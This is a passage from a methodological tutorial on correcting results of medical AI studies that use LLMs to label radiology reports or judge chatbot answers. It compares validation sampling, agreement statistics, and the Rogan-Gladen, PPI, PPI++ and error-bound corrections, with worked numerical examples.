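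A random sample large enough to measure sensitivity for a rare condition may cost too much to label. Researchers can instead sample more heavily from cases likely to be positive. *Detecting Laterality Errors in Combined Radiographic Studies*, which looked for left–right mix-ups in X-ray reports, oversampled the rare reports with errors for a second radiologist to label. The radiologist did not know the original labels or how many errors the sample contained. Hiding the proportion of errors matters because a reader who expects many positives may label more cases positive.

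The true status of most cases is unknown, so researchers have to sample by something they already have, such as the LLM's label. Suppose the hospital with 10,000 scans draws 150 reports that the LLM labelled positive and 150 that it labelled negative:

| LLM's label | Reports in the study | Reports sampled | Bleeds found by radiologists | Reports each sampled one represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
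| Positive | 1,230 | 150 | 117 | 8.2 |
| Negative | 8,770 | 150 | 1 | 58.5 |

Counting the sampled reports directly gives the LLM a sensitivity of 99% (117 out of 118) and a specificity of 82% (149 out of 182). Both are wrong, because the sample contains far too many reports that the LLM labelled positive. To correct this, the researchers multiply each count by the number in the last column. The sensitivity becomes 94% and the specificity 97%, close to the true values of 96% and 97%.

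The specificity estimate is now fairly precise, but the sensitivity estimate depends on a single missed bleed, because sampling by the LLM's label is good for finding false positives but poor for finding missed bleeds. The sensitivity estimate would have been 100% if the radiologists had found no bleeds among the negative reports, and 89% if they had found two.

Researchers can use the tested system's output to find bleeds that the LLM missed. If the two systems' errors are independent, the tested system flags about 470 of the scans that the LLM labels negative, and these include about 36 of the 40 missed bleeds. A random 150 of those scans would contain around 11 missed bleeds. The researchers still need a random draw from the other 8,300 negative reports, which include any bleeds that both systems missed. They also need to record each case's chance of selection, because no one can reweight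 the results without it.

Harrabi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A multiview video–text model detects obstructive coronary stenosis*, tested an AI system for coronary angiograms partly on labels that an LLM had extracted from reports. Two cardiologists reread a sample of 236 reports, stratified by disease severity. The LLM's sensitivity was 96% to 98% and its specificity was 99%. Severe disease is more common in such a sample than in ordinary practice, so the share of positive labels that were correct in the sample would not carry over to the full dataset.

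### Why error rates may not transfer

An LLM's error rates depend on the hospital's reports, the prompt and the version of the LLM, so rates from an earlier study may not be a safe substitute for a new validation sample. Goodman and colleagues first used the same prompt at both of their health systems. The LLM's specificity was 98% in the Maryland system and 93% at Johns Hopkins, and the share of its positive labels that were correct fell from 78% to 40%. Lower prevalence at Hopkins would by itself have reduced that share only to about 67%. Researchers who applied the Maryland specificity to Hopkins would have expected about 23 false positives there, but the LLM gave about 70.

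The lower specificity has several possible reasons. The Hopkins patients had all spent time in intensive care, while the Maryland sample covered general admissions. Hopkins also used a later version of GPT-4 Turbo. Some of the apparent errors were the reviewers' own. If the 35 notes they mislabelled were already among the false positives in this first run, the LLM's actual specificity at Hopkins was about 96%. The revised prompt raised the measured specificity on the same notes to 96% and lowered the sensitivity from 96% to 94%.

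Moassefi and colleagues sent one script and prompt to several US hospitals, which compared an LLM's labels with those of local investigators. The Mayo Clinic had developed the prompt, according to Ridley, in *LLMs perform well for annotating radiology reports*. Three of the hospitals used Llama 3.1 70B, with these accuracies (Mayo reported two configurations):

| Finding | Mayo Clinic | Massachusetts General | UC San Francisco |
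|---|---|---|---|
| Cervical spine fracture | 96%, 94% | 82% | 78% |
| Progression of glioma (a brain tumour) | 95%, 93% | 89% | 80% |
| Subarachnoid haemorrhage | 93%, 88% | 99% | 99% |
| Pneumonia | 95%, 92% | 99% | 99% |
| Liver metastases | 89%, 85% | 97% | 99% |
| Average | 94%, 90% | 93% | 91% |

The journal version, *Cross-Institutional Evaluation of Large Language Models for Radiology Diagnosis Extraction* (2025), describes "high consistency across sites and pathologies". That is true of the averages but not of the individual findings. With 100 reports per finding at each site, the 95% interval for accuracy on spine fractures runs from about 69% to 85% at San Francisco and from 90% to 98% for Mayo's better configuration. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large. A San Francisco team that relied on Mayo's accuracy figure when evaluating a fracture detector would expect 4% to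 6% of labels to be wrong, when the actual share was 22%.

When Massachusetts General also tried a configuration named "simple", accuracy rose from 82% to 97% for spine fractures but fell from 97% to 66% for liver metastases. Two of the three hospitals reached 99% accuracy for pneumonia, although Klenske, writing in the Radiological Society of North America's *Daily Bulletin*, singles it out as difficult because reports describe it ambiguously.

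Performance sometimes transfers to a new hospital. In *Deep learning to automate the labelling of head MRI datasets*, Wood, Kafiabadi and colleagues (2021) trained an earlier kind of language model on reports from King's College Hospital in London. Its area under the ROC curve for separating normal from abnormal reports changed by only 0.001 on 500 reports from another London hospital group. Kreutzer and colleagues found that GPT-4o's accuracy on thumb X-ray reports was 99.0% in Aachen and 98.1% in Cologne. That is a small drop in accuracy, but the error rate roughly doubled, from 1.0% to 1.9%. Researchers can find out whether performance transfers to their own data only by checking some of their own cases. Published error rates can still help them decide how many to check.

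### What agreement statistics hide

Many studies summarise a validation sample with a single figure, such as the percentage of labels on which the LLM and the experts agree. This figure can be high for an LLM that misses many positives. Pak and colleagues had an LLM list the symptoms in 303 admission notes, choosing from 404 possible symptoms. It was right about 99.3% of the 122,412 possible labels, but its sensitivity was only 69.7%. A typical note mentions four or five of the 404 symptoms, so a program that never reported any would also be right nearly 99% of the time. (The two physicians who reviewed the notes differed from each other about as much as the LLM differed from them.)

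Cohen's kappa adjusts for agreement by chance, but it still combines false positives and false negatives into one number. It also changes with prevalence. An LLM with 95% sensitivity and specificity has a kappa of 0.90 at a prevalence of 50%, 0.76 at 10% and 0.26 at 1%.

Readers cannot tell from kappa alone how an LLM's errors will distort a study, because LLMs with the same kappa can distort it in very different ways. At a prevalence of 10%, an LLM with 64% sensitivity and no false positives also has a kappa of 0.76. Suppose the tested system has a sensitivity and specificity of 95%, and its errors are independent of the LLMs' errors. Its observed sensitivity is 66% against the first LLM's labels and 95%, the correct value, against the second's. Its observed specificity against the second LLM's labels is slightly low, at about 92%.

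A high kappa also does little to prevent false conclusions when researchers compare groups. Arawjo simulated judges with known biases, such as a preference for longer answers, and ran ordinary significance tests on their uncorrected scores. The groups were equally good, so only 5% of the tests should have found a difference. On rating scales, false findings were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers often call "almost perfect", and fell to 5% only when agreement was above 0.99. With yes-or-no labels, a higher kappa reduced the risk, but about 37% of tests still gave false findings at a kappa of 0.81.

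This is probably because a small bias towards one group barely affects overall agreement, and a test can detect that bias more easily when the judge makes little random error. The 37% rate applies to the biased judges in the simulation, while the rate for unbiased judges stayed at 5%. However, kappa does not show whether a study's judge is biased.

Arawjo also gives a real example. A panel of six LLMs scored 860 student essays on four topics, and its agreement with human raters was 0.66, which is usually considered "substantial". The panel's scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), but the human scores for the same essays did not (p = 0.47). The panel had overrated essays on one topic by 0.15 points on a five-point scale.

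The Mayo Clinic judge has better agreement than that, matching physicians on 93.1% of exchanges, with a kappa of 0.852. Collaco and colleagues sorted the exchanges into four categories, according to whether the question was within the virtual assistant's scope and whether the assistant handled it properly. The study is more careful than most. Two physicians graded each exchange independently and settled any differences by discussion, with a third physician if necessary.

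The team also published the full table of errors, which shows a weakness not visible in the kappa. Specificity, defined in this study as the share of out-of-scope questions that the assistant properly declined or redirected, was 57.1% according to the physicians and 64.6% according to the judge. Only 77 of the 1,285 questions were out of scope, so mistakes about them hardly affect the overall agreement. Of the 51 exchanges the judge counted as properly declined, the physicians considered nine within the assistant's scope.

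In this study the physicians graded every exchange, so their figures can stand on their own. To use the judge on exchanges that no physician has read, the team would need to add several things:

- **A corrected result with an uncertainty range.** The team found no significant imbalance between the judge's two kinds of error (p = 0.11), but a much better or worse assistant would upset that balance.
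- **New validation samples.** The judge's error rates could change with each new version of the assistant, and the out-of-scope questions need a larger sample.
- **A check for shared errors.** The judge and the assistant both use Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the team acknowledges that this may have influenced the results. Running a judge built on another company's model on the same exchanges would help to show how much.
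- **Intervals that allow for repeat patients.** The exchanges came from 112 patients, about 11 each, but the analysis treated them as unrelated, so the intervals may be too narrow.
- **A review of the answers that the judge wrongly accepted.** The team examined 50 good answers that the judge had rejected, and found that it was mostly being stricter than the physicians. It did not publish a similar review of the 35 bad answers that the judge accepted, which are the more dangerous mistakes for patients.

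### Matching the report or matching the patient

When the labels come from radiology reports, most validation samples compare the LLM's labels with those of an expert who reads the same report. A label then counts as correct even when it repeats the radiologist's mistake. *Standardizing Longitudinal Radiology Report Evaluation via Large Language Model Annotation* (2026) therefore warns readers to treat its labels as documented findings, not as "absolute clinical truth". *Who labels best?*, a comparison of methods for labelling reports on pulmonary embolism, lists the same limitation.

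Wood and colleagues compared their model's labels with neuroradiologists' readings of the reports, and separately with neuroradiologists' readings of the MRI scans. For abnormalities of the blood vessels, the model's sensitivity was 90% against the reports and 81% against the scans, and its specificity fell from 88% to about 83%. For masses, there was almost no change. The scan readings covered only 100 examinations per category, so the sizes of these drops are uncertain.

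The team suggests that radiologists often leave out minor findings when a scan shows something more serious, and write for the doctor who requested the scan. For example, a radiologist may mention slight brain shrinkage to a neurologist who suspects dementia but omit it from a report for a surgeon treating an aneurysm. Using a better LLM would not recover findings that the radiologist left out of the report.

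Errors in the reports add to the LLM's errors in reading them. If radiologists' reports mention 95% of real bleeds and the LLM correctly reads 96% of those reports, it labels only about 91% of patients with a bleed as positive. In the angiogram study, cardiologists checked the LLM against written reports, so its sensitivity of 96% to 98% does not include variation in the visual estimates of coronary narrowing behind those reports. Harrabi and colleagues cite evidence that such estimates vary by 7.6% to 22.5% within and between observers.

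Researchers can narrow their claim to the tested system's agreement with radiologists' reports. To claim a sensitivity for the disease itself, they need experts to read the images for a random part of the validation sample without seeing the reports. Wood and colleagues did this for 250 scans when they tested their normal-or-abnormal label. Later evidence can also help. Kreutzer and colleagues used follow-up imaging to settle findings that the original reports had left uncertain.

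## Correcting the result and calculating its uncertainty range

A validation sample shows how often the LLM is wrong and how well the tested system performs according to the experts' grades. Methods for correcting an LLM-labelled result rely on these two kinds of information to different degrees, which explains most of their strengths and weaknesses.

A single example can show how they compare. Suppose a clinical chatbot answers 90% of questions correctly, and an LLM judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70% grades 2,000 of its answers. Researchers also choose another 200 answers at random, which both the experts and the judge grade. If every count comes out exactly as expected, the validation sample looks like this:

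| Experts' grade | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 162 | 18 | 180 |
| Incorrect | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 168 | 32 | 200 |

The judge accepts 1,680 of the 2,000 test answers, so the uncorrected result is 84%. Its ordinary 95% interval is 84% ± 1.6 percentage points, which does not include the true value of 90%.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published a way to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues apply it to LLM judges. The correction reverses the formula for a judge's expected score. If p is the uncorrected result and J is the judge's Youden's J, the tested system's true accuracy θ is:

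θ = (p + specificity − 1) / J

The judge in the example would accept 30% of the answers even if all of them were wrong. Subtracting those 30 points from 84 leaves 54, and dividing by J, which is 0.6, gives a corrected result of 90%.

The uncertainty range also has to allow for doubt about the judge's error rates. Lee and colleagues take theirs from a 2014 method by Lang and Reiczigel. Let n be the number of test answers, and let m₀ and m₁ be the numbers of incorrect and correct answers in the validation sample. The variance of the corrected result is approximately:

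[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁ ] / J²

The three terms in the numerator cover the sampling of test answers (12% of the variance in the example) and uncertainty about the judge's specificity (18%) and sensitivity (70%). Multiplying the square root of the variance by 1.96 gives a range of ± 7.8 points. Having the judge grade an unlimited number of test answers would narrow the range only to ± 7.4, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 validated answers.

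The full version of the interval adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts behind each error rate, adds about two of each to the counts behind the judge's test score, and shifts the centre slightly. These adjustments make the interval more reliable in small samples. In the example they barely change it, from 82.2%–97.8% to 81.7%–98.0%. In Lee and colleagues' simulations with 200 validated answers, the full version contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time at every accuracy level they tried.

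They also propose a rule for choosing how many correct and incorrect answers to validate, based on a small pilot sample. In the example, the rule gives about 50 incorrect and 150 correct answers, which would produce a range of ± 8.0 points, compared with ± 9.3 for 100 of each. The random sample, with 20 incorrect and 180 correct answers, gives a slightly narrower range than either, because the rule is an approximation for judges that make few errors. A random sample also lets the researchers estimate the chatbot's accuracy directly from the experts' grades, which the Rogan-Gladen correction does not do.

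### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the judge's sensitivity and specificity. It measures the judge's average bias in the validation sample and removes it from the test score:

PPI estimate = judge's score on the test answers + (experts' score − judge's score on the validation sample)

In the example this is 84% + (90% − 84%), or 90%. The range is ± 5.0 points, clearly better than the Rogan-Gladen correction.

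The researchers could also ignore the judge and use only the expert labels. The experts found 180 of 200 randomly chosen answers correct, which gives an estimate of 90% ± 4.2 points. Both corrections produce a wider range than this. The PPI range is wider because the judge disagrees with the experts on 24 of the 200 answers, more than the 20 that the chatbot got wrong, so the difference between the two sets of grades varies more from sample to sample than the experts' grades do.

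A later version, *PPI++*, solves this problem by giving the judge less weight. It starts from the experts' score and adjusts it:

PPI++ estimate = experts' score + λ × (judge's score on the test answers − judge's score on the validation sample)

The adjustment accounts for chance differences in difficulty between the validation sample and the test answers. Suppose the random validation sample contained easier questions, and the experts accepted 93% of its answers and the judge 86%. The judge still accepts 84% of the test answers, which suggests that the sample made the score about two points too high by the judge's standards. Plain PPI subtracts the full two points from the experts' 93% and gives 91%. With a λ of 0.37, PPI++ subtracts 0.7 points and gives about 92%. With a λ of 0, it would leave the 93% unchanged.

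The best λ depends on how well the judge's grade predicts whether an answer is correct. In the validation sample, 162 of the 168 answers that the judge accepted were correct (96%), and 18 of the 32 that it rejected were also correct (56%). Multiplying the difference between these rates (0.40) by the share of all answers that only the judge graded (2,000 out of 2,200) gives a λ of 0.37. With this λ, the range is ±3.7 points.

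| Method | Result | 95% range | Number of expert labels that would give the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 84% | ± 1.6 points | Not comparable, because the result is biased |
| Rogan-Gladen | 90% | ± 7.8 points | 56 |
| PPI | 90% | ± 5.0 points | 139 |
| Expert labels alone | 90% | ± 4.2 points | 200 |
| PPI++ | 90% | ± 3.7 points | 256 |

The last column is the *effective sample size*, the number of expert labels that would give an equally narrow range without the LLM. With PPI++, the judge's 2,000 grades narrow the range as much as 56 extra expert labels would. The Rogan-Gladen correction gives a wider range than the researchers would get from the expert labels alone, even with 140 fewer of them.

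### Why a weak judge adds little

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this ranking holds generally for yes-or-no grades. In large samples, PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen whenever the judge is imperfect but better than chance. PPI++ does at least as well as PPI and reaches the lowest variance possible from these data without further assumptions. Maximum likelihood, which finds the accuracy and error rates that best fit both sets of grades, matches PPI++. So does an "efficient" estimator that replaces each of the judge's grades with the share of answers with that grade that experts found correct. In the example, each accepted answer would count as 0.96 of a correct answer and each rejected one as 0.56.

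The limit depends on R², the squared correlation between the judge's grades and the experts'. Arawjo gives a formula for the effective sample size:

effective sample size = expert labels / (1 − R² × (1 − expert labels / all answers))

In the example, R² is only 0.24, although the judge agrees with the experts on 88% of answers. Most answers are correct, so a judge that marked every answer correct would agree with the experts 90% of the time and add no information. With a judge that had 95% sensitivity and specificity, R² would be 0.61, and the 200 expert labels would give about the same precision as 445 expert labels without a judge.

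Arawjo recommends aiming for an R² of at least 0.4. In his simulations, expert labels at that level gave about as much precision as 1.5 times as many would have given alone. The Mayo Clinic's judge would easily meet this standard, since its published error counts imply an R² of about 0.70. If physicians had graded a random 200 of the 1,285 exchanges instead of all of them, PPI++ would have made the result about as precise as one from 490 physician grades, assuming the exchanges are unrelated. The range would have been about ± 4.0 points, instead of ± 6.2 from the 200 grades alone.

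R² measures how useful the judge's scores are for the correction, not how closely they agree with the experts'. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) point out in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* that even scores that run opposite to the experts' can reduce the number of expert labels needed, because the correction can give them a negative weight. Chen, Guo and Li show that, when estimating a simple proportion, a better formula cannot save more than the fraction R² of the expert labels. Researchers who want a narrower uncertainty range need a better judge, more expert labels or additional information about each answer.

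Some judges in real use are much weaker than the one in the example. Chen, Lu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 predict people's votes in three match-ups between AI models on Chatbot Arena. Their J was between 0.14 and 0.46. The team kept a random tenth of the votes as the validation sample, about 41 to 49 votes per match-up, and repeated the analysis with 1,000 random splits. Average widths of the 90% intervals, from end to end, were:

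- 76 to 96 percentage points for Rogan-Gladen
- 35 to 44 points for PPI
- 27 to 30 points for PPI++

Rogan-Gladen's intervals always contained the true win rate, but an interval 90 points wide gives almost no information. PPI++ did far better, although its judges may not have helped at all. By a simple calculation, 41 to 49 votes alone would give a 90% interval about 23 to 26 points wide.

Lee and colleagues derive the conditions under which expert labels alone are better than a corrected judge. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal and the number of test answers is unlimited, both must be above about 85% for the Rogan-Gladen correction to give a smaller variance than expert labels alone at a true accuracy of 50%. At a true accuracy of 90%, both must be above about 93%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate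 enough on the AlpacaEval benchmark.

For grades on a scale, such as 1 to 5, Chen, Lu and colleagues found in simulations that PPI and PPI++ gave valid intervals even when the relationship between the LLM's ratings and true quality was not linear. In those cases, however, calculating the average expert score separately for each LLM rating, or fitting a flexible curve, gave narrower intervals. The Rogan-Gladen correction has no direct equivalent for a continuous quality score.

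### Correcting sensitivity and specificity

When the LLM labels reports and the researchers want the tested system's sensitivity, they can reverse the formula for observed sensitivity in a similar way. If SpL is the LLM's specificity and P(...) is a share of all cases, then:

corrected sensitivity = [P(both positive) − (1 − SpL) × P(system positive)] / [P(LLM positive) − (1 − SpL)]

In the running example of 20,000 head CTs, the LLM and the tested system each mark 2,800 scans as positive, and they agree on 1,850 of them. The LLM's specificity is 95%. The calculation in scans is:

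(1,850 − 0.05 × 2,800) / (2,800 − 0.05 × 20,000) = 1,710 / 1,800 = 95%

This recovers the true sensitivity from an observed value of 66%. The formula does not include the LLM's sensitivity because bleeds that the LLM misses shrink the numerator and the denominator by the same proportion. The formula for corrected specificity is the same, except that "negative" replaces "positive" and the LLM's sensitivity replaces its specificity.

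The formula gives the right answer if researchers know the LLM's specificity exactly, but small errors in that figure matter a great deal. In this example, overestimating or underestimating the LLM's specificity by one percentage point shifts the corrected sensitivity by about nine points. The general multiplier is:

((1 − prevalence) × tested system's J) / (prevalence × LLM's J)

At a prevalence of 1% it would be 99, which makes the correction useless in practice.

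Suppose experts check 1,000 randomly chosen reports and find no bleed in 900 of them. They can then measure the LLM's specificity to within about 1.4 points. Multiplying that margin by nine and adding the sampling error of the 20,000 scans gives a range of roughly 82% to 100% for the tested system's sensitivity. But the experts also confirmed bleeds in the other 100 reports. If the tested system flagged 95 of those, its sensitivity is 95%, with an interval of about 89% to 98%. As in the chatbot example, the corrected estimate is less precise than one based only on the expert labels used to make the correction.

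At the hospital with 10,000 scans, the system's sensitivity appeared to be 71%. Correcting it with the validation sample gives 89%, close to the true 90%. But because the LLM's specificity is uncertain, the corrected sensitivity ranges from 83% to over 100%.

The formula also requires the tested system's errors to be independent of the LLM's. If the tested system flagged 450 of the LLM's 900 false positives, the formula would return an impossible 117.5%.

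PPI can avoid both problems. Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026), in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*, extended it to the true positive rate (sensitivity), the false positive rate (1 minus specificity) and the area under the ROC curve. The calculation for sensitivity has four steps:

1. Calculate the tested system's sensitivity in the validation sample, using the experts' labels.
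2. Calculate it again in the same sample, using the LLM's labels.
3. Calculate it in the full dataset, using the LLM's labels.
4. Subtract the result of step 2 from that of step 3, multiply by a weight and add this to the result of step 1.

Any bias in the LLM's labels affects steps 2 and 3 equally on average, so it cancels out, even if the LLM and the tested system make the same mistakes. The researchers estimate the weight from the data to minimize the variance. For the other two measures, they follow the same steps with a different metric.

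In the running example, where experts validated 1,000 of the 20,000 reports, the best weight is about 0.2. It narrows the range for sensitivity from ± 4.3 points with the experts' labels alone to ± 4.0, as if the experts had confirmed 115 bleeds instead of 100. The gain is small because a third of the LLM's positive labels are wrong. But the estimate no longer depends on knowing the LLM's specificity to a fraction of a percentage point.

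For each setting, Zou and colleagues tested their method on 2,500 simulated datasets with 1,000 labelled cases each. The intervals contained the true value about as often as they should, whether the predictions used in place of the missing labels were excellent or random noise. Even with random noise, the method narrowed the intervals for the true and false positive rates, though not for the area under the curve. The unlabelled cases helped with those rates even without useful labels because they show how often the tested system gives a positive result overall.

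They also provide versions that reweight validation samples deliberately drawn with extra positives or other imbalances. These versions require that every case had some chance of selection and that cases with the same recorded features were equally likely to be selected, whatever their true status.

### When the validation sample comes from other data

To reduce expert labelling, a team may want to reuse labels from last year or from an earlier version of the chatbot instead of labelling a random sample of the current data. Lee and colleagues argue that Rogan-Gladen suits this case better than PPI. PPI assumes that the judge's average bias is the same in both datasets, but this bias changes with the tested system's accuracy, even if the judge behaves as before. Rogan-Gladen requires only that the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

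Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, replies that these error rates often do change. He compared judges' grades on answers from two AI models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, to questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. With Gemma 4 as the judge, J was similar for the two models in mathematics, at 0.64 and 0.67, but in biology it was 0.18 for Gemma 3's answers and 0.53 for Qwen's. Applying the judge's error rates on one model's answers to the other's would have been reasonable in mathematics but badly wrong in biology.

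Both arguments are correct, because they concern different kinds of change. The next table applies each method to a new version of the chatbot, whose true accuracy is 90%, using 200 expert labels from an old version. In the middle column, the old version was right 70% of the time and the judge's error rates are unchanged. In the last column, both versions are right 90% of the time, but the judge is more lenient with the new version's longer answers, so its sensitivity rises from 90% to 95% and its specificity falls from 70% to 50%.

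| Method | Accuracy changed | Judge's error rates changed |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 84% | 90.5% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 90% | 100.8% |
| PPI | 82% | 96.5% |
| PPI++ | 77% | 92% |
| Old expert labels alone | 70% | 90% |

In the middle column, Rogan-Gladen gives exactly the true value, while PPI and PPI++ do worse than no correction. In the last column, Rogan-Gladen has the largest error because it divides any unexpected change in the judge's score by J. This multiplies the change by 1.7 here, and would multiply it by more than five if J were 0.18. PPI++ comes close to the true value only because it relies on the old labels, and the old version happened to have the same accuracy.

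Researchers usually cannot tell in advance which kind of change they face. Both are likely in clinical data. For example, when an LLM read admission notes at two health systems, prevalence and measured specificity both differed between them. Fresh expert labels from the current data would avoid the dispute, and PPI++ is the more precise method when they are available. If fresh labels are impossible to get, Rogan-Gladen is the better choice, provided there is evidence that the judge's error rates are stable. Fiedler recommends reporting J with a confidence interval for each tested system. The same check matters when reusing one validation sample for several systems.

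Zou and colleagues' weighting can partly correct for recorded differences between the datasets, such as the share of intensive-care patients, but it cannot correct for unrecorded ones.

### How the methods fail with few expert labels

The Rogan-Gladen correction becomes unstable when the validation sample is small. With 50 expert labels instead of 200, the chatbot example would include only about five incorrect answers for measuring the judge's specificity. The corrected result would have a standard error of about 7.7 points, which is larger than the six-point bias the correction is meant to remove. In this example, the correction needs about 80 expert labels before it brings the result closer to the truth on average. Fiedler cites 2003 work by Greiner showing that in epidemiology, too, the corrected estimate can have a larger mean squared error than the uncorrected one. The uncorrected result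 is still a poor choice because its narrow interval doesn't account for the bias. Using the 50 expert labels alone would give a standard error of 4.2 points, smaller than that of the corrected result.

In Chen, Lu and colleagues' simulations with 20 expert labels, Rogan-Gladen estimates were noticeably biased, and their intervals were often too wide. Overly wide intervals are safer than falsely precise ones, but readers may learn little from them.

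PPI can also give a range that is too narrow. If the judge agrees with the experts on all 30 validated answers, PPI treats the judge as perfect. With 2,000 test answers and an accuracy of 90%, the range is then only ± 1.3 points. By the rule of three, the judge could still be wrong about nearly 10% of answers. Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary cases to the validation sample, one false positive and one false negative, and disclosing them. With plain PPI, this widens the range to about ± 9 points.

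PPI++ also has to estimate λ from the expert labels, and this estimate can be poor when there are few labels. Arawjo's software pulls λ towards a more stable value and includes the uncertainty in λ in the result. He cites a finding by Eyre and Madras that, with very few expert labels, PPI sometimes does worse than using those labels alone, even though PPI++ cannot do worse in large samples.

Using the same expert labels to build the predictions and to correct them is another risk. In simulations in *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), PPI without a safeguard against this gave 95% intervals that contained the true value only about 87% of the time when a tenth of the cases had labels. That share stayed close to 95% with a prediction rule fixed in advance or with *cross-fitting*, which builds the predictions on one part of the labelled data and corrects them on another.

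Researchers also disagree about how to calculate the interval in small samples. Martinon, Merad and Raki (2026), in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, recommend the usual normal approximation with at least 50 expert labels and a bootstrap with fewer. A bootstrap repeatedly redraws cases from the sample and measures how much the result varies. In Arawjo's simulations of ordinary evaluations, which did not correct for LLM errors, most bootstrap intervals were too narrow with fewer than 100 cases, and he advises against them. Martinon and colleagues' published test of their bootstrap method used 500 expert labels, so it does not show how well the method works in smaller samples. Labelling at least 50 cases is safer than choosing between these two recommendations.

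The small number of confirmed positives in a random sample also limits estimates of sensitivity. Zou and colleagues' simulations used 1,000 labelled cases and do not show how well the intervals work with only a few dozen positives.

### Choosing a method

Researchers do not need to program these methods themselves. Lee and colleagues provide Python code for the Rogan-Gladen correction and its interval, and Chen, Lu and colleagues provide code that compares the correction with PPI, PPI++ and the efficient estimators. Arawjo's Python package, evalstats, corrects averages and significance tests with PPI++ and reports R². Martinon and colleagues' package, GLIDE, also handles samples stratified by type of case and samples that include more of the cases where the judge is unsure. Both kinds of sample require a record of how the researchers chose the cases.

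| Situation | Suggested method | What must be true | Main weakness | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no grades, with at least 50 random expert labels from the current data | PPI++ | Experts labelled a random sample, separate from the cases used to write the prompt | Adds little if R² is low | evalstats, GLIDE |
| Ratings on a scale, with random expert labels from the current data | Efficient estimator, or PPI++ | The same | A flexible curve needs more labels | Code by Chen, Lu and colleagues; evalstats for PPI++ |
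| Sensitivity, specificity or area under the curve, with expert labels from the current data | PPI estimators by Zou and colleagues | Random selection, or a known chance of selection for every case | Needs enough confirmed positives | Scripts by Zou and colleagues |
| Accuracy, with expert labels only from older data | Rogan-Gladen with the Lang-Reiczigel interval | The judge's sensitivity and specificity have not changed | Very wide ranges, or large errors, when J is low | Code by Lee and colleagues |
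| Sensitivity, with expert labels only from older data | Corrected-sensitivity formula | The LLM's specificity has not changed, and errors are independent | Unusable for rare conditions | A spreadsheet |
| R² below 0.2 | Expert labels alone | Experts labelled a random sample of the current data | Wide range unless there are many labels | Any statistics package |
| Fewer than 15 expert labels | No corrected result until experts label more cases | – | – | – |

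## Setting bounds when the LLM and the tested system may share errors

Suppose the hospital takes its LLM's sensitivity and specificity, both 95%, from a separate study, and no expert has labelled any of the scans that the tested system analysed. The hospital can't count how often the LLM and the tested system are wrong about the same patient, and it can't use PPI without expert labels for these cases. It can still calculate a corrected sensitivity, but the formula is valid only if the LLM and the tested system make errors independently. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* simulated tests with correlated errors and found that this kind of correction gave incorrect estimates that changed with prevalence.

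The hospital can instead drop the assumption and calculate *error bounds*, the lowest and highest true values compatible with its data.

### Why the errors may overlap

The tested system, which analyses the scan, and the LLM, which reads the radiologist's report, can both miss a faint bleed. This can happen even when the LLM reads the report perfectly, because the radiologist may have missed the bleed too. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* (Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues, 2023) describes the general problem that severe cases are easier for every test to detect, so different tests tend to miss the same mild ones. The tested system and the LLM can also share false positives. The imaging system may mistake a calcification for blood, and the same calcification may lead the radiologist to write "possible small haemorrhage", which the LLM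 may label as a bleed.

The tested system can also influence the report directly. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of dental imaging AI, distinguishes a reference standard's accuracy from its independence, which requires that whoever set the standard had no access to the data under test. A radiology report may lack this independence if the hospital was already using the system. If a radiologist accepts a false alert and writes it into the report, the LLM will count the alert as correct.

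An LLM judge can make the same errors as the system it grades. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on a set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. A judge that shares a model's mistake marks it as correct, so judges overrated models that were less accurate than they were, especially models from the judge's own company.

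If a judge shares a system's mistakes, its specificity on that system's answers will be lower than a separate study would suggest. Researchers can set bounds on the system's true accuracy by repeating the Rogan-Gladen correction over a plausible range of specificities. The chatbot in the earlier example scored 84% with a judge whose sensitivity was 90%. Its true accuracy would be 90% if the judge's specificity were 70%, 85% if it were 50%, and 70% if it were 30%. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each pair of judge and model against true labels.

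### Two ranges that are easy to confuse

Chavoshi and colleagues calculated which scores a study could report for a system whose true performance is known. In the running example of 20,000 head CTs, a system with a true sensitivity and specificity of 95% could have an observed sensitivity from 64% to 100%.

The hospital works in the opposite direction, from an observed sensitivity of 66.1% to the true sensitivities that could have produced it, which range from 47.5% to 97.5%. Someone who mistook the first range for this one would wrongly rule out a true sensitivity of 50%.

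### Calculating the bounds

Obradović (2022), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, derived the second range for medical tests and proved that it is the narrowest possible without further assumptions. The calculation needs the LLM's error rates and a table that compares its labels with the tested system's results:

| | LLM positive | LLM negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
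| System flags | 1,850 | 950 | 2,800 |
| System clears | 950 | 16,250 | 17,200 |
| Total | 2,800 | 17,200 | 20,000 |

1. **Estimate the number of bleeds.** The LLM labels 14% of scans positive. The Rogan-Gladen correction gives a prevalence of (0.14 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.9 = 10%, or 2,000 bleeds.
2. **Divide up the LLM's labels.** With a sensitivity of 95%, the LLM finds 1,900 of the bleeds and misses 100. The other 900 positive labels are false.
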